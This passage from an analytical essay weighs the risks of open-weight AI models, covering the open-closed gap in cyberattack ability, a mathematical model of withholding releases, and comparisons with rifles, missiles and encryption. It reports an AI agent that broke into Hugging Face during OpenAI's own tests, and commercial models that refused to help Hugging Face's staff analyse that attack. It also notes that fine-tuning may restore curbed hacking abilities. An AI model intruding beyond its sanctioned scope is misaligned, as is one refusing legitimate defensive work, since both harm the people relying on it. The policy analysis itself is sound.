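
Most users would do better to pay a host than to run a private copy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the $64 that a private copy costs each hour would buy 6.4 million tokens of output. Anyone who needs less than that pays extra for a private copy. The extra money mainly buys privacy, which matters to a hospital with patient records but also to someone planning a crime. A host's checks therefore work best on people with no strong reason to avoid them.

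The hardware is also a less useful warning sign than ammunition. A person buying rifle cartridges probably has a rifle, but someone renting chips could be running almost any program. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so users don't have to depend on American ones. The hardware barrier largely disappears for smaller models, since some can run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

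### Changes, traces and lawful users

Nearly 200 variants, copies and derivatives of the Kalashnikov have appeared since the 1940s. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The counts aren't equivalent, because the rifle figure covers distinct types, while many of the Qwen models are probably near-duplicates. Still, a factory that changes a rifle has to alter its tools and test the result, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model can try several versions and discard most of them.

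A fired gun usually leaves a bullet or cartridge case, and forensic examiners can sometimes match the marks on it to one weapon. The output of identical copies of a model has no comparable marks to show which copy produced it, so investigators of an AI-run attack have to rely mainly on the victim's records.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of such records. An AI agent broke into the company's systems, and staff reconstructed what it had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI then disclosed that the attack had come from its own cybersecurity tests, and its investigation named an unreleased research model as the main cause, according to Commey. A criminal running downloaded weights would have no reason to publish such an investigation, and the weight files wouldn't show who had downloaded them.

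Possession of an open model isn't suspicious. A private person who keeps a shoulder-fired missile at home is almost certainly breaking the law, while someone with Kimi K3 on a hard drive may be a student. Police in many countries can ask a rifle owner for a permit, but a permit system for popular models would mostly cover people who had done nothing wrong.

### How far open models trail closed ones

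Controls on a closed model protect against a dangerous ability only until an open model has the same ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

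AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated networks. In one, which involved 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

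AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. The estimate may also not hold for the next generation of models, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 and the July results don't show how soon open models will match them.

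The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the 32-step attack.

Later that month British and American officials tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Z.AI's own score on that test more than doubled with GLM-5.3, so a single release can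 evidently change the gap a good deal.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in general ability as the number of days between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score and the release of the open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, and DeepSeek's R1 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish.

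K3.1 Pro may be more than 64 days behind in cyberattacks. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), though users may be able to restore some of them with further training. All these figures count from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had the same ability in private for some time before that.

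### Whether a released model ages

People claim that a model soon loses its value because better ones replace it, but also that a released model will always be as dangerous as it was on the day it was released. These claims seem to conflict.

The first claim is right about competition. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Its score on Raschka's chosen index was still 337, but the best closed model had reached 368. A company that sells a coding assistant will lose customers if its model falls a year behind. Rifles fall behind newer designs much more slowly.

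The second claim is right about the files. Weights don't deteriorate, unlike a shoulder-fired missile, whose batteries run down. But the harm a model can do also depends on its target. If a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and defenders use a newer model to find and fix those flaws first, the old model becomes less dangerous to every hospital that installs the fixes. Some hospitals won't install them, and some kinds of harm can't be fixed this way. For example, a model that is good at talking people out of their savings doesn't become much worse at it because a better model exists.

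Old weights can even become more dangerous as AI hardware gets cheaper and users find better ways to fine-tune a model and give it better tools. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, cites a finding that AI hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. If rents fell at that rate, the chips that cost $64 an hour today would cost about $11 in five years.

A criminal would probably switch from an old model to a newer open one that did the same thing more cheaply. The cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, according to figures that Gomes quotes. Smaller, equally capable models presumably account for much of that fall. Removing an old model therefore achieves little once a better open one exists. The level of ability available to anyone can rise with each release but hardly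 ever falls.

This matters for a proposal to wait for an incident before restricting releases. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments will act after the first serious incident, and that early incidents will probably be small, because AI will double the effectiveness of an attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold. A ban at that point would stop newer releases but leave older models in circulation, which might be acceptable if those models were only slightly dangerous. Astral Codex Ten admits that the argument's main weakness is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

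### What withholding a model buys

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey's July 2026 paper builds a mathematical model of this. It compares access through a provider, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no restrictions. The main variables are:

- λ_S, the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute through theft, distillation, a rival's release or any other route. The average wait is 1/λ_S years.
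- λ_D, the same rate for ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain software.
- ρ, the discount rate, which makes later access count for less than earlier access.
- Misuse by opportunists, who would have no access to a similar model without a public release.
- The benefits of wider access, and a one-time cost for the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

If A is the discounted time for which a group has access while the developer withholds the model, the difference between attackers and defenders is:

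A_S − A_D = (1/ρ) × [λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)]

This is positive exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's standard example, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, the attackers' advantage is about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months.

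The result doesn't imply that the developer should publish, because publication would also help opportunists and can't be undone. Commey therefore calculated overall welfare for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, provider access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 7 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for provider access rose to 32 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33 per cent.

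A government can't use the model to choose the best policy, because nobody has measured the rates it depends on. The model is more useful for working out what a claim about delay has to establish. For instance, AISI's figure of four to seven months is the age of the closed AI model that an open one matches, not the time a particular criminal or hospital needs to put a substitute to use.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to hospital security teams six months before publishing it. Each team needs six months on average to turn access into working protection, which is a rate of μ = 2 a year. A rival will publish a similar model after six months on average, roughly in line with AISI's estimate, so λ_S is also 2. (The figures for the teams are invented.) If τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance that a team is ready before either model becomes public is:

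μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)) = 2/4 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.43

| Situation | Chance that a team is ready in time |
|---|---|
| Six-month head start, no rival | 63% |
| Six-month head start, with the rival | 43% |
| Unlimited head start, with the rival | 50% |
| Six-month head start, with the rival, teams twice as fast | 63% |

Once a rival is likely to publish, holding the model back forever adds only seven percentage points, while helping the teams work twice as fast adds twenty. Paying to test and install corrections may therefore help more than a longer delay.

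The formula treats the rival's timing as very unpredictable, with publication as likely in any given week as in the next. If the rival published after exactly six months, the chance would go back up to 63 per cent. The calculation also counts no benefit when a team finishes a week late, though its hospital would still be safer than if the team had never started.

The Hugging Face case shows that withholding weights can also hurt defenders. The company's staff first asked commercial models on other companies' servers to analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the attacker's commands as a request for help with hacking. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey is cautious about this case because nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time the open model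 saved. A provider could also give known responders an emergency exemption, which would solve part of the problem without publishing any weights.

### Encryption, centrifuges and missiles

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical objects that officials can trace, but less well on software. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but failed because people could copy the code. Gomes concludes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium, and therefore wants governments to build controls into chips. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce some extreme risks.

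Shoulder-fired missiles seem to be a counterexample. They spread much less than rifles because they were hard to produce and only a few countries could supply the know-how. Leading AI models are also hard to produce. Hedlin cites one count of significant models in 2025 that lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from Britain and France.

Missile controls could survive a failure by one supplier. When China apparently licensed its version of a Soviet missile to Pakistan, Pakistan still had to build each one, and most other countries were no closer to making their own. But if one developer publishes a model, every country can have it the same day, so having few suppliers helps much less. If there were five capable developers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 per cent. With ten developers,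 it would fall to 35 per cent.

The encryption comparison has weaknesses too. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can reconstruct 2.8 trillion weights from a paper about them. Encryption runs on any laptop, while the largest models need a rack of expensive chips. A good encryption method stays useful for decades, so one leak could largely defeat the controls. Leading models fall behind within months, so a government that failed to stop last year's release may still gain by reviewing next year's.

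Gomes's comparison is therefore more convincing for weights that are already public, and the missile comparison is more convincing for models that only their developers hold. A thief who published a developer's files would move a model from the second group to the first within hours, so careful release decisions are of little use if the developer can't also keep its servers secure.
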